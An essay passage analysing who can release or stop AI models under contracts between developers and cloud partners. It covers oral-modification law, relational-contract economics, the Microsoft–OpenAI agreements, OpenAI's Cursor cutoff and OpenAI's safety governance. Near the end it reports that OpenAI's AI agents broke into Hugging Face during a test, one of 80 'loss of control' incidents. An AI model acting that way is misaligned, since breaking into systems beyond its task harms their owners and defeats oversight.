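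The parol evidence rule often leads to the same result. Under this rule, if a court finds that the parties meant a written contract to be complete, it will not use their earlier statements to add to the contract or contradict it. An entire-agreement clause is good evidence of that intent. However, courts may still use earlier statements to interpret an ambiguous term. If the contract allows the cloud company to offer "approved versions", the developer could cite the remark to show who was supposed to approve them.

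Neither doctrine applies to a promise made six months after signature. That promise would change an existing contract, and many contracts contain a no-oral-modification clause, which requires changes to be made in a signed document. Rock Advertising rented London offices under a contract with such a clause and owed its landlord, MWB, more than £12,000. Rock Advertising's director telephoned an MWB credit controller and proposed a new payment schedule. He believed she had agreed, but she thought they were still negotiating, and her boss then rejected the proposal. MWB locked Rock Advertising out. The trial judge found that the credit controller had agreed and had apparent authority to do so, but the Supreme Court held the change invalid because nobody had put it in writing and signed it. The cloud company could use the same defence even if everyone remembered the promise.

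American courts traditionally took the opposite view. In 1919 Benjamin Cardozo, then a judge in New York, reasoned that people who can make a contract can always change it, including the clause that forbids changes: "You may put it out by the door; it is back through the window." New York has since changed the rule by statute. Under *N.Y. General Obligations Law Section 15-301*, as reproduced by Public.Law, a contract that bars oral changes can generally be changed only in a writing signed by the party being held to the change. "Agreement" in this section includes a promise, according to FindLaw's *New York Consolidated Laws, General Obligations Law*. The developer would therefore need only a short note confirming the promise, signed by the cloud company.

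A history of informal dealing may not protect the developer. Arnold & Porter's *Importance of a Writing Under New York Law* (2013) describes a property buyer who lost a deposit after missing a closing date. The buyer claimed that the parties had agreed to postpone it again, noting that they had changed the date orally before. The appeal judge responded by citing the New York statute. The argument "We always ask you first" also relies on what the parties have usually done.

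Conduct can sometimes waive a right, if a party behaves as though it will not insist on it. The New York State Senate's *Modification, Rescission and Waiver* sets out the rule for sales of goods, which would apply to a hosted AI service only by analogy. An oral change that fails to modify the contract can still operate as a waiver, but the party that made the waiver can withdraw it for the future by giving reasonable notice, unless the other side has relied on it so heavily that withdrawal would be unjust. So if the cloud company had asked the developer before each of five releases, it could probably announce that it would stop asking from next month. To prevent this, the developer would have to show heavy reliance, for example that it had closed its own monitoring team because it expected to be consulted.

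New York courts also enforce some oral changes that a party has already begun to carry out, as New York Appellate Digest's *Partial Performance of an Oral Modification Will Allow Enforcement* explains. The courts generally look for conduct that makes sense only if the parties agreed to the change. Asking a supplier's opinion before a launch is ordinary courtesy, so five polite emails might not be enough to show an agreement. The developer would have no easier a case under English law, because the UK Supreme Court would require words or conduct showing unequivocally that the change was valid despite its informality, and something more than the informal promise itself.

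Waiver is probably a bigger danger to a developer that already has a written right. Suppose the contract requires the developer's approval for every new version, but the developer has let several through without comment. The cloud company can now argue that the developer waived the requirement. Unwritten practice may therefore weaken a right the developer already has, even though it might not create a new one.

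### Control over whatever the contract leaves out

Economists have studied gaps in contracts mostly with factories and suppliers in mind. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart argued in 1986 that no contract can cover every use of an asset, so somebody must have the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. In their theory, this "residual control right" belongs to the asset's owner. Hart and John Moore extended the theory in 1990 to groups of people and assets. Because the owner can exclude other people from the asset, the owner has power over everyone whose work depends on it.

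The theory applies only partly to AI models, because it depends on an owner being able to withhold the asset. A developer that has delivered a working copy to a cloud company can withhold only the next model, so the cloud company has much of an owner's practical power over the current one, at least until a court intervenes.

A company can also have the right to decide and still have little influence. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and real authority in organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority depends on who has the information. A developer may be entitled to approve its partner's product, but if only the partner has tested it and the launch is days away, the developer will probably approve it. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the factors that increase a subordinate's real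 authority, and both are common before an AI release. Similarly, when only one company has seen the evidence of misuse, that company has more real authority over whether to stop the model.

An unwritten understanding rests on trust, or at least self-interest. A relational contract is an informal agreement that the parties keep because they value their future dealings. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the fact that a boss in a firm can always overturn a subordinate's decision. Letting the subordinate decide is therefore only a promise, which lasts as long as the boss finds it worth keeping. A partner with its own working copy of a model is in much the same position as the boss.

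### When a promise stops being worth keeping

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (2001), in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm*, work out when such promises hold between companies. For one party's promise, the condition in simplified form is

G ≤ (V − F) / r

where G is the one-time gain from breaking the promise, V is the party's yearly profit while cooperation lasts, F is its yearly profit after cooperation ends, and r is the yearly interest rate. Dividing by r turns a permanent yearly loss into a single sum in today's money.

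Suppose a cloud company has promised not to launch a model until the developer agrees. In this invented example, the cloud company earns $30 million a year from the partnership while it has the developer's goodwill, which brings early access and help from the developer's engineers. It would earn $22 million a year under the written contract alone. At an interest rate of 10%, the goodwill is worth (30 − 22) / 0.10, or $80 million.

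In a normal year, launching a few weeks early would bring in perhaps $20 million, and the cloud company keeps its promise to wait. Then a competitor announces a similar model, and being first becomes worth $100 million. Breaking the promise now pays $20 million more than keeping it. The cloud company's incentives have changed, though its people are as honest as before, and the developer may not realize this because it has seen the promise kept several times.

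The $80 million limit depends on assumptions that could easily be wrong. The table changes one at a time.

| Situation | Largest gain the promise can withstand |
|---|---|
| Original figures | $80 million |
| Another developer's model raises the fallback profit from $22 million to $27 million | $30 million |
| Each year there is a 10% chance that the partnership ends for some other reason | $36 million |
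| The developer forgives a breach after two years | About $14 million |
| The developer gives a $4 million yearly discount for as long as the promise holds | $120 million |

The row on forgiveness is perhaps the most realistic. Baker and colleagues assume that after one breach the injured party never enters another informal agreement with the offender. Large AI companies have so few possible partners that they may not be able to refuse one permanently. GPT-4 went into Bing Chat only months after the test in India. A partner that expects forgiveness has much less reason to keep its word.

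The discount works because it moves some of the developer's benefit from cooperation to the partner, which is more tempted to cheat. With the discount, the partner would keep its promise even when faced with the $100 million launch. But the developer must still gain enough from cooperation to keep its own promises, because in the full model cooperation lasts only if the two parties' combined temptation to cheat is no greater than the relationship's combined value to them.

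The main finding of Baker and colleagues is that the same promise may hold or fail depending on who owns the asset, which here is the model's weights. Suppose the developer has the only copy of the weights and could earn $20 million by using the model elsewhere. To launch early, the cloud company would have to pay the developer to cooperate. If the two split the gain from a deal equally, as Baker and colleagues assume, the price is $60 million and the cloud company is left with $40 million. That is below the $80 million limit, so it keeps the promise. This is an argument for developers to keep control of the weights, but Baker and colleagues also find that a supplier that owns the asset may put effort into making it valuable to other buyers just to improve its bargaining position.

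The model is awkward for safety because it treats the developer's consent as something the partner can buy. It also counts only the two companies' profits, so harm to hospitals or the public from an early launch matters only as far as one of the companies expects to pay for it. A promise can therefore fail in the cases where outsiders most need it, and the two companies could agree to a launch that neither should make.

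Baker and colleagues discuss the economist Benjamin Klein's observation that companies often supplement an incomplete contract with informal promises, and that after a shock one of them may break such a promise simply by enforcing the written terms. In the example, the cloud company can launch early without violating its contract if it starts reading the contract literally, and an entire-agreement clause supports that reading.

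### The case for informality

Trying to write everything down would be a mistake, because a court can enforce a term only if the parties can specify it in advance and later prove whether somebody kept it. Nobody can do that for "safe enough" before the model exists. A contract written in 2022 about chatbots, for example, would have been a poor guide to a model that writes and runs its own code. Baker and colleagues point out that informal agreements let the parties use detailed knowledge of their own situation and adapt as they learn more. They mention that a 1,700-page contract between General Motors and the United Auto Workers still had important gaps, which informal agreements covered.

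Speed also matters, and Lord Sumption acknowledged that informal agreements are quick and need no lawyers. If a contract allows a suspension only after both companies sign a notice, a dangerous model may stay up all weekend while someone tries to reach an executive who can sign. Anthropic responded faster to its testing problem because it did not wait for a joint decision, so a badly written rule could well have been worse than no rule. According to Anthropic, it stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first suspicious records, a Thursday, and notified Irregular the following Monday.

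These are good reasons not to write down in advance what the companies should decide about every future model, but much weaker reasons for leaving open who decides. A contract can name the person who may suspend a model, and a substitute for when that person is unavailable, while leaving them free to judge evidence that nobody foresaw. A court can check whether the named person gave the order. Naming one person will probably also make an emergency stop faster, because the engineer who receives the call doesn't have to work out whether the caller has the authority to order it.

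Economic theory partly supports this division. *Externalities, Communication and the Allocation of Decision Rights* models an organisation whose members can assign the right to decide by contract but cannot contract on the decisions themselves. The best arrangement gives control to the party with the most at stake. When there are several areas of decision, splitting control between the parties may be better, unless the decisions depend heavily on each other. Release and resumption probably do, since a company that can restart a model without its partner's agreement can undo that partner's stop. The theory covers only the stakes of the organisation's own members, so it does not establish how much weight the public should have.

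Anthropic used this kind of division after the misunderstanding with Irregular, when it signed an agreement with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the incidents. According to Anthropic, the agreement runs for eight weeks unless both sides extend it, and gives METR access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. The two organisations could agree on these terms without knowing what METR would find.

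Under an unwritten understanding, a partner that launches early can tell the developer, and perhaps sincerely believe, that the decision was always its own. Even if a contract specifies who decides, a partner that has the weights may still launch early and argue later if the launch is worth $100 million. But it would then be breaking the contract and would have to weigh the likely damages against its gain.

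## What do contracts between developers and cloud companies say about release and stopping?

Microsoft and OpenAI have publicly described their agreements several times, but none of the descriptions covered here mentions a right for either company to veto a model's release or recall a model. Most of the published terms concern where OpenAI may sell its models, how long Microsoft may use them and who gets the revenue. These terms still affect release and stopping, because a company with a licence until 2032 has some reason to think it may keep running the models it licensed.

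The contracts may include powers that the companies didn't announce. The companies described the contracts in short lists of main points for customers and investors, and such lists could easily leave out a suspension clause.

### The first three agreements

In July 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI and became its exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said it would license some of its technology, but only technology from before artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do most valuable work better than people can. Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling that technology. Microsoft invested again in 2021, and the companies said very little about the terms. In January 2023 they announced a third, much larger investment. Microsoft would use OpenAI's models across its products, and Azure would remain OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider.

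The AGI limit formally gave OpenAI considerable power over release. In 2023, OpenAI held that its board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and that Microsoft's licence did not cover such a system. The board could therefore have withheld the most powerful models from Microsoft without showing that Microsoft had done anything wrong. This power applied only to AGI systems, and none existed yet.

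The limit would have been hard to use because declaring AGI would have set OpenAI against the company that supplied its computers and much of its money. A declaration also would not have stopped any model that Microsoft already had. OpenAI never declared GPT-4 to be AGI, so the limit did not apply to the test in India.

### Microsoft's power to block a merger

A contract term from 2019 reportedly gave Microsoft a veto over OpenAI's mergers. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter that if another careful, well-intentioned project came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. People at OpenAI called this the merge-and-assist clause. It was meant to prevent a race in which two companies cut corners on safety because each feared the other would finish first.

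Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands during the Microsoft negotiations. Altman agreed to the top demand, which was to keep merge-and-assist. In June, as the deal was closing, Amodei found that someone had added a provision allowing Microsoft to block any OpenAI merger, according to the New Yorker's account, which thezvi quotes. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," Amodei recalled.

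Amodei says that Altman denied the provision existed when confronted, and that he then read it aloud to Altman and eventually had another colleague confirm to him that it was there. Altman told the New Yorker that he does not remember this. The confrontation is therefore disputed, or at least unconfirmed by Altman, and Amodei now runs a competitor. But Altman's reply, as quoted, does not deny that the merger provision was in the contract.

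Whether the provision betrayed the charter depends on what assisting a rival would have involved. OpenAI could have stopped training new models and lent its researchers to the safer project without merging, so a veto over mergers would not have prevented that. On this reading, Amodei's figure of 80% seems too high. An investor putting in $1 billion also has an ordinary reason to want such a veto, since a competitor could otherwise absorb the company it invested in.

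Amodei still had a good argument, because a merger was the most complete way to end a race, and after the deal OpenAI could no longer promise one on its own authority. Readers of the charter couldn't have known this because the contract was not public. Similarly, a developer may sincerely publish a policy of withdrawing dangerous models after signing a contract that lets a partner keep them running.

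The promise was also vague about when it applied. In June 2025 Altman wrote on his blog that "the takeoff has started", meaning the rapid improvement of AI towards superhuman ability. The New Yorker article suggests that this was arguably when the charter called for OpenAI to stop competing and start cooperating, but OpenAI kept competing. A Microsoft veto can't explain that, because nobody appears to have proposed a merger for Microsoft to block.

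### What changed in October 2025

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a new agreement with Microsoft as part of its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a profit-making company with a stated public purpose. After the conversion, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, worth roughly $135 billion. Until artificial general intelligence (AGI), Microsoft would keep exclusive rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, and OpenAI's API (the interface through which other companies' software uses its models) would stay exclusive to Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform.

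OpenAI gave up much of the power that the AGI limit had provided. An independent panel of experts must now verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. More importantly, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032 and now include models built after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". OpenAI's directors could previously have kept such models from Microsoft by declaring AGI.

This phrase is the only mention of safety in the announced terms, and OpenAI did not explain it. It might mean that Microsoft has to run post-AGI models with certain filters, or that OpenAI may hold back a model until Microsoft meets some standard. Only the second meaning would amount to release authority. The announcement also leaves open who judges whether a guardrail is appropriate. Because the phrase is attached to post-AGI models, it doesn't obviously apply to any model Microsoft was running at the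 time.

The expert panel's announced job is to verify that OpenAI has reached AGI, not to judge whether a system is safe. Verification would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity and OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft. A panel could conclude that a system is AGI and have no say in whether anybody should release it. OpenAI did not announce who appoints the experts or what definition of AGI they apply, and both matter because so much money depends on their conclusion.

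Microsoft's rights to the weights are clearer. Its "research" rights, which cover the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models, end when the panel verifies AGI or in 2030, whichever comes first. The agreement excludes model weights, model architecture and the code for running and fine-tuning models from this category. So Microsoft will probably have a claim to the weights of OpenAI's products until 2032, even if it loses access to the methods much earlier. It is unclear from the announcement which weights Microsoft physically has, but a company with a contractual right to a copy could probably get one.

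The research category also includes models that OpenAI intends only for internal use or research. If OpenAI decided that a model was too dangerous to sell and kept it for its own researchers, Microsoft would apparently still have some rights to it as research until those rights expired. Those rights may well not include selling the model, but OpenAI's decision not to release it would not necessarily keep it inside OpenAI.

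Two other terms limit what each company may build or publish:

- If Microsoft uses OpenAI's intellectual property to develop AGI before anyone has declared it, its models are subject to limits on computing power. OpenAI described these as much larger than the systems that trained the leading models of 2025, so they probably did not restrict Microsoft at first.
- OpenAI may release models with open weights if the models "meet requisite capability criteria". OpenAI had already published two such models in August 2025, so either Microsoft had agreed to them or the older contract left some room.

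Of the terms in the announcement, the one on open weights comes closest to giving a partner control over a developer's release. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft evidently sets conditions on which weights OpenAI may publish. It is hard to tell whether the criteria serve safety, because a limit on capability would stop OpenAI from publishing the weights of dangerous models but would also protect Microsoft from having to sell a model that its customers could download for free. OpenAI has not said what the criteria are or who applies them.

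### The dispute over Amazon and the 2026 amendment

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and new partners, including Amazon. In a joint statement that day, OpenAI and Microsoft said the announcement did not change their agreement (OpenAI, 2026). Azure remained the only cloud for "stateless" access to OpenAI's models, in which the model answers each request without keeping a record of earlier ones. Stateless requests from any product OpenAI built with Amazon would also run on Azure.

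This exclusivity also made it easier to stop a model. An Amazon customer's request might involve three companies, but the model that answered it ran on Microsoft's cloud, so shutting it down there would also have shut it down inside the Amazon product. Exclusivity exists for commercial reasons and gives one cloud company a great deal of power, but it leaves fairly few places where someone has to turn a model off.

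If press reports are right, the companies did not agree for long about what their contract meant. The February statement described partnerships like the one with Amazon as something the contracts had always allowed for. In March, Microsoft was considering legal action over OpenAI's $50 billion deal with Amazon, according to Windows Central's *The work we’re doing together remains ambitious*. Either one of them had learned something new about the deal, or they had been reading the same terms differently all along. Written contracts do not prevent such differences, but they give a court a text to interpret, and this probably helped to bring both sides back to negotiate.

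On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement with Microsoft. Microsoft's licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI may serve all its products through any cloud company. The earlier exclusivity would have lasted until AGI, according to WAM's *Microsoft, OpenAI rewrite partnership* (2026). The Indian Express' *OpenAI loosens Microsoft ties, opens door to Amazon and Google Cloud* (2026) reports that the amendment also removed a clause that would have let OpenAI stop paying Microsoft once it reached AGI. OpenAI's payments, which are subject to a total limit, now continue through 2030 whatever its technology can do.

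| Agreement | Microsoft's licence | Exclusivity | What AGI would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Some technology from before AGI | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud | The licence would not cover it |
| 2021 | Little announced | No change announced | No change announced |
| 2023 | Models for use across Microsoft's products | Azure is OpenAI's only cloud | OpenAI's board decides; the licence would not cover it |
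| October 2025 | Models and products through 2032, including after AGI | Intellectual property and API, until AGI | After a panel verifies it, exclusivity, revenue share and research rights end |
| April 2026 | Models and products through 2032 | None, but products normally ship first on Azure | No effect on payments; other effects not announced |

In their April announcement, the companies mentioned neither the expert panel nor the safety guardrails. They called the change an amendment, so the terms they did not mention may well still apply. Even if the panel remains, it has less to decide, because exclusivity has ended and the payments no longer depend on AGI. Of the consequences announced in 2025, only the end of Microsoft's research rights could still depend on the panel's decision.

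One April term might give Microsoft some control over the timing of OpenAI's releases. OpenAI's products ship first on Azure "unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support the necessary capabilities". Suppose OpenAI finishes a product that operates a customer's computer, and Microsoft has the technical means to host it but thinks it unsafe. Read literally, the exception applies only if Microsoft both cannot support the product and chooses not to, so it would not apply here. OpenAI would still have to launch first on Azure, and Microsoft could in practice veto the release by refusing to host it.

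Windows Central paraphrases the term with "or" in place of "and". On that reading, OpenAI can launch elsewhere if Microsoft refuses, so Microsoft has no veto. This is the more sensible commercial arrangement and probably what the companies intended. The full contract presumably settles whether Microsoft may delay a competitor's product, but the public has only weak evidence, the best of which is one conjunction in a press announcement.

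### Who could stop what under the published terms

Suppose OpenAI finds a serious fault in a model that Microsoft has built into its Copilot assistant. OpenAI can turn the model off on its own service, but it needs Microsoft's agreement or an unannounced contract term to remove it from Copilot. Microsoft could point to its licence, which runs through 2032. OpenAI could answer that the licence doesn't cover dangerous models, but the April announcement makes no such exception.

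Microsoft's power to stop an OpenAI model is not much clearer. It can presumably remove the model from its own products whenever it likes, because a licence permits use but does not normally require it. It has announced no right to make OpenAI stop selling the same model directly. As the owner of Azure, it may be able to shut down some of OpenAI's service, but OpenAI can now move to another cloud. Its 27% stake is too small to outvote the other shareholders. After Altman's dismissal and return in 2023, Microsoft also had a non-voting seat on OpenAI's board, so it could have heard about a planned release but could not have blocked it.

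The April amendment also changed who loses money when a model stops. The Indian Express puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at 20%. If OpenAI withdraws a model that earns $100 million a month on its own service, then OpenAI loses $80 million of that and Microsoft loses $20 million. (If OpenAI's payments would have reached the total limit by 2030 anyway, Microsoft may get the same amount in the end and OpenAI bears nearly all the loss.)

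The result is different if Microsoft earns the $100 million by selling the model itself. Microsoft no longer passes some of its revenue on to OpenAI, so if it stops at OpenAI's request, it loses the full $100 million and OpenAI loses no revenue share. OpenAI might even gain, since some of Microsoft's customers could move to OpenAI's own service once the fault is repaired there. OpenAI now has less to lose by asking for a stop, so Microsoft has more reason to wonder why it is asking.

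These figures leave out other losses, including any fall in the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and the harm to both companies if a faulty model caused a scandal. But a Microsoft product manager who has to decide quickly whether to stop a model will probably think first about this quarter's sales. A contract term specifying who compensates whom for a stop would make that decision easier, but neither company has announced one.

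### Published terms for customers, secret terms for partners

Cloud companies publish the rules they apply to ordinary customers. AWS, for example, uses these rules to suspend a Bedrock customer's access because of that customer's conduct. Such terms are of little use when the problem is with the model rather than the customer's conduct.

Whether the developer can order a stop depends on its negotiated contract with the cloud company, and these contracts remain secret. Anthropic's distribution agreements with Amazon, Google and Microsoft are not public, and neither is the full text of the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. An accounting company that builds its product on Claude through Bedrock can read its entire contract with AWS and still not know whether Anthropic could have the model withdrawn tomorrow, or whether AWS could refuse.

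Scheduled retirement raises the same problem in a milder form. Microsoft follows Anthropic's timetable for retiring Claude on Foundry, but the published terms for OpenAI's models include no similar arrangement. Microsoft's licence might entitle it to keep offering a model for years after OpenAI has retired it. Some customers would welcome this, because changing models means retesting their software. But if OpenAI had stopped looking for faults in the old model, Microsoft would have to find them itself.

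### OpenAI's decision to cut off Cursor

The best public example of a developer using a written right to stop comes from a contract with a product company. Anysphere makes Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose among several companies' models. Reuters reporters Shah and Kalia wrote that SpaceX, Elon Musk's company, agreed in June 2026 to buy Anysphere for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August. SpaceX also owns xAI, which competes with OpenAI.

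On August 28 OpenAI notified SpaceX that it intended to end its contract to supply models to Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) explains that the contract gave OpenAI a limited period to cancel after a change of control, meaning a change in the other company's ownership. OpenAI gave 76 days' notice, the longest the contract allowed. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Cursor could end the arrangement sooner.

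A change-of-control clause gives powerful stop authority because it doesn't depend on fault. OpenAI only had to show that Cursor had a new owner, which nobody disputed, rather than prove that Cursor had misused a model or that SpaceX would. Under a clause that allows a stop when a model is "unsafe", by contrast, the partner can demand evidence and then argue about it for weeks.

But OpenAI had to decide whether to cancel within a set time of the sale, before it had seen how SpaceX would run Cursor. If it had waited and found a problem six months later, it would have needed another ground for stopping. A deadline like this protects the partner from an indefinite threat of cancellation, but it also encourages the developer to cancel early and negotiate afterwards.

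OpenAI let Cursor keep its existing models until November but refused to give it any new ones, including the upcoming Astra. It therefore used its release authority immediately, but delayed using its authority to stop existing models. This order is often easier for a developer, because customers complain much more about losing a model than about not getting the next one.

OpenAI explained that it couldn't be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms of service. It said that after Musk bought Twitter, which is now part of SpaceX, Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. It added that more capable models gave it greater responsibility for how partners used them. OpenAI's usual safeguard with large partners is a custom contract, which works only if the partner complies.

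OpenAI also had an obvious commercial motive. It sells its own programming tool, Codex, and IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) says the decision "turns model access into a competitive instrument". OpenAI and Musk had also just been opponents in court. Gear Live's *OpenAI Is Pulling Its Models Out of Cursor* (2026) pointed out that the stated reason had nothing to do with Cursor's code or unpaid bills.

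The details favour the commercial explanation, in my reading of them only moderately.

OpenAI left its existing models in Cursor for 11 weeks, which would make little sense if it had thought they were dangerous there. IDC notes that developers could also keep using supported OpenAI models inside Cursor with their own API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer. But OpenAI never claimed there was an emergency, and a developer with a personal key deals with OpenAI directly, so OpenAI can cut off that one account without relying on SpaceX. Distrust of SpaceX and a wish to weaken a competitor would have led to much the same decision, and OpenAI may have had both motives.

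The immediate harm to Cursor would probably have been modest. Cursor said OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic, and it could offer other companies' models instead. A product built on a single developer's model would have had 76 days to replace that model or shut down.

The shutoff did not happen. When November 12 came, OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On December 2, OpenAI announced a new agreement with SpaceX that keeps OpenAI's models in Cursor, which SpaceX had by then renamed Grok Build, and adds Astra. The agreement includes stronger protections on the use of the models and their outputs, and OpenAI improved its own safeguards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). The companies kept the financial terms secret.

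Neither company has explained what the new protections are. OpenAI's supporters could say that the threat worked because it won better protections from a partner OpenAI didn't trust, but outsiders can't check this. The August decision looks like a reasonable use of stop authority if the protections are strict, and more like a bargaining move if they are weak. Clubic also repeats unconfirmed guesses by the technology site TechCrunch that OpenAI wanted the revenue before selling shares to the public, and that SpaceX wanted to protect a $60 billion purchase and perhaps to rent OpenAI its data centres.

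Either way, the next time OpenAI tells a competitor to stop running a model because of a safety problem, the competitor may suspect another negotiation and ask for proof before it acts. The clause that OpenAI used would not help with a safety problem anyway, since a model can turn out to be dangerous without an acquisition, and 76 days is far too long to leave a dangerous model running.

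## Do the companies' safety policies reach models run by a partner?

A developer whose contract has no emergency clause may still have a published safety policy. Several large AI companies have one, often called a frontier safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a powerful model needs before release. But a developer can give orders only to its own staff, so a partner doesn't have to follow the policy unless a contract requires it.

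OpenAI is a useful test case because it has also put part of its safety procedure into a signed, public agreement with the state of California.

### Who decides on a release at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models that could help people make biological or chemical weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or speed up AI research. It addresses only "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model counts as High if it makes an existing route to such harm significantly more dangerous, and as Critical if it could open a new route. The framework requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a High model and while it is still developing a Critical one.

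Before a release, OpenAI's staff run automated tests and write up what the model can do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI's own leaders, reads this report and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reviews a second report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the remaining risk. The group may then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or propose stricter conditions.

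The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and can accept the remaining risk. He also appoints the group's members to one-year terms and may decide without them. OpenAI says the group cannot block a decision by delaying it. OpenAI's board may reverse the chief executive's decision, and its Safety and Security Committee may review it.

These rules would have helped Mira Murati with GPT-4 Turbo. They cover an updated model if its abilities have grown unexpectedly, and they leave doubtful cases to the advisory group. An executive who heard that the lawyers had excused a model from review could now ask the group. The chief executive could still release the model against the group's advice, but he would have to make that decision himself.

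The test in India fits the rules less well. OpenAI's framework requires a review of every frontier model that "we plan to deploy externally", but the plan to deploy in India was Microsoft's. The framework also requires a review when the conditions of a model's deployment change significantly, for example when customers may fine-tune it or when OpenAI publishes its weights. Giving a cloud partner a working copy is arguably such a change, because it too puts the weights on somebody else's machines, but the framework has no clause on copies that a partner hosts. Even if it did, the review would cover OpenAI's delivery of the model, and Microsoft would still decide what to do with the copy afterwards.

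### What happens after release

OpenAI's framework has much less on stopping a model than on releasing one. If the company finds reasonable evidence that its safeguards are failing, it will check that evidence and review whether the safeguards are sufficient. In an emergency, the advisory group can work on a fast track while its chair coordinates an "immediate reaction" with the company's leaders. The chief executive's authority over final decisions presumably includes ordering a shutdown, but the framework sets no threshold at which he must do so and doesn't specify who would judge whether the model could return to service.

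Many of OpenAI's safeguards work only where it can see and control the traffic, so they do not cover a copy of a model on a partner's servers. The copy keeps its training to refuse dangerous requests, because that training is part of the weights. But the partner has to supply its own user monitoring, identity checks and account bans, which may be better or worse than OpenAI's.

So a report that finds the safeguards sufficient on ChatGPT may be wrong about the same model in a partner's product. OpenAI's rules call for a new review when changed conditions mean that the old report is "no longer reasonably applicable", and the advisory group could treat each partner's service as a changed condition. The group would then need the partner to describe its monitoring honestly and in some detail, which OpenAI's policy does not require the partner to do.

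### The committee and California

The Safety and Security Committee is a committee of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI's profit-making company. In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) had already stated, in an update on its voluntary commitments, that the committee could delay a release. That autumn OpenAI needed California not to object to its conversion into a public benefit corporation, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, obtained more definite terms. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, gives the committee these powers and protections:

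- The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.
- Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's board, but he may attend all of the company's board and committee meetings.
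- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.

The second power is the most valuable because it lets the committee halt a release when it is worried, without having to show that the model crossed a threshold someone set a year earlier. A committee that could only check whether a model had passed OpenAI's tests could not act on a danger the tests had missed.

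The approval right is harder to interpret. In the Preparedness Framework, the chief executive decides and the committee may review the decision. Under the memorandum, the committee seems to have a say before the company acts. The contract would presumably prevail over the policy, because the company can rewrite only the policy alone. But the approval right has to be "consistent with current practice" before the conversion. The memorandum does not describe that practice, and the reference to it is odd in a document with an entire-agreement clause. If the committee used to receive a briefing and raise no objection, the company might argue that an "effective" approval right requires nothing more.

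The word "release" is also ambiguous. Halting a release most naturally means preventing one or stopping one already under way, and a model that has been on sale for six months has already been released. The committee could probably still act, because it can require safeguards generally and oversees "model development and deployment", and deployment continues for as long as people use the model. But a lawyer who wanted to keep the model running could argue otherwise.

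The committee also depends on what OpenAI's executives tell it. Kolter must receive whatever the company's directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety material they get. This is an improvement, but he would still not have learned about the test in India, because nobody had told the directors about it.

### How California can enforce the terms

Either side can take a dispute about the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither can end it without the other's written consent. OpenAI must send the attorney general the contract that creates the approval right. It must also notify him before making any material change to the committee's authority, but it does not need his agreement. The memorandum sets no minimum notice period for changes to the committee, though it requires at least 21 days' notice for certain other changes, such as a sale of control over the company.

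It also sets no penalty for a breach. The attorney general would have to ask the court for an order, or argue that he had accepted the conversion in reliance on representations that turned out to be untrue. He reserved all his rights, so the second argument may be the more threatening.

The contract behind the approval right would be awkward to enforce in any other way, because its parties are the nonprofit and a company whose directors the nonprofit appoints. If the nonprofit's board disliked the company's conduct, it would hardly need to sue, since it could remove those directors. But the board might not want to act. The memorandum requires only one nonprofit director besides Kolter to stay off the company's board, and gives OpenAI a year to arrange that. The others may serve on both boards, so much of the time the same people could be supervising themselves. Directors who serve on both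 must take annual training on their duties to each body.

California has shown that it will take OpenAI to court. In November 2026 Bonta sued the company after a series of incidents. In the best known, in July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Bonta described it as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A case about the committee would differ because the court would have to decide what the approval right covers before deciding whether the company had ignored it.

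### Can the committee stop Microsoft's copy?

The committee's mandate covers the nonprofit "and its controlled affiliates", which include OpenAI's for-profit company. Microsoft falls outside the mandate because the nonprofit does not control it. The memorandum binds only its two parties and does not mention Microsoft or any other partner.

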